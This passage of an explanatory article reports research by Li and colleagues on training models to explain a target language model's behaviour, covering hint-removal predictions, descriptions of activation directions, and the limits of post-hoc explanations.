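| Copy of the target, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Different model (Llama-3.1-8B), trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Copy of the target, no explanation training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, the copy predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, badly underestimating how often hints mattered. Training corrected most of this error.

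Li and colleagues interpret the advantage over Llama as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. A simpler possible explanation for the hint result is that a copy of the target does better by repeating the target's computation, without any separate ability to inspect it. To predict what the target would answer without the hint, the copy can answer the question itself, while Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own.

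In a third experiment, models described the kinds of text that activate a given direction inside the target model, Llama-3.1-8B. The reference descriptions came from an automated method that searches for the description that best predicts when the direction is active. On a scale from 0 to 100 for similarity to these references, a trained copy of the target scored 76 and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77. Copying the description of the most similar direction in the training data scored 59. On whole activations from ordinary text, which were unlike the training examples, the copy and Llama-3-8B scored 50 and 49, far ahead of Qwen3-8B (21) and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B (34 at best). Having activations similar to the target's therefore seems to matter more than being the same model.

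The quality of the ground truth limits what this kind of training can achieve. The reference descriptions in the third experiment contain errors, and the trained explainer's descriptions predicted activity slightly better than the references did. Removing a hint is a more direct test, but like deleting a single word, it can miss repeated evidence. If the question and the hint both point to A, the target may still answer A without the hint, so a correct prediction of "unchanged" could wrongly suggest that the target did not use the hint.

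Both premises of the argument against rationales still apply to these descriptions. Training changes the explainer but not the target, so the descriptions are post-hoc explanations of the target. Each description also covers only the part of the input named in the question. For the film review, someone could ask whether the label would change without *Spielberg*, but they would have to suspect the name first, or else ask about every word and then about combinations of words.

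Rerunning the target model without a single word is about as easy as asking a trained explainer about that word, and it gives the ground truth. An explainer is more useful when there are many questions to screen or when the user can't intervene on the target. Li and colleagues say that explainers' descriptions must always be checked with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

They also suggest reversing the procedure, by writing an explanation of how the model ought to decide and fine-tuning the model until its behaviour matches. The explanation may be wrong at first. "The label depends on the script, the cast and the ending" would then be guidance for training instead of a report of how the model already decides. To test the training, researchers could replace *Spielberg* with another name and check that the label stayed the same.
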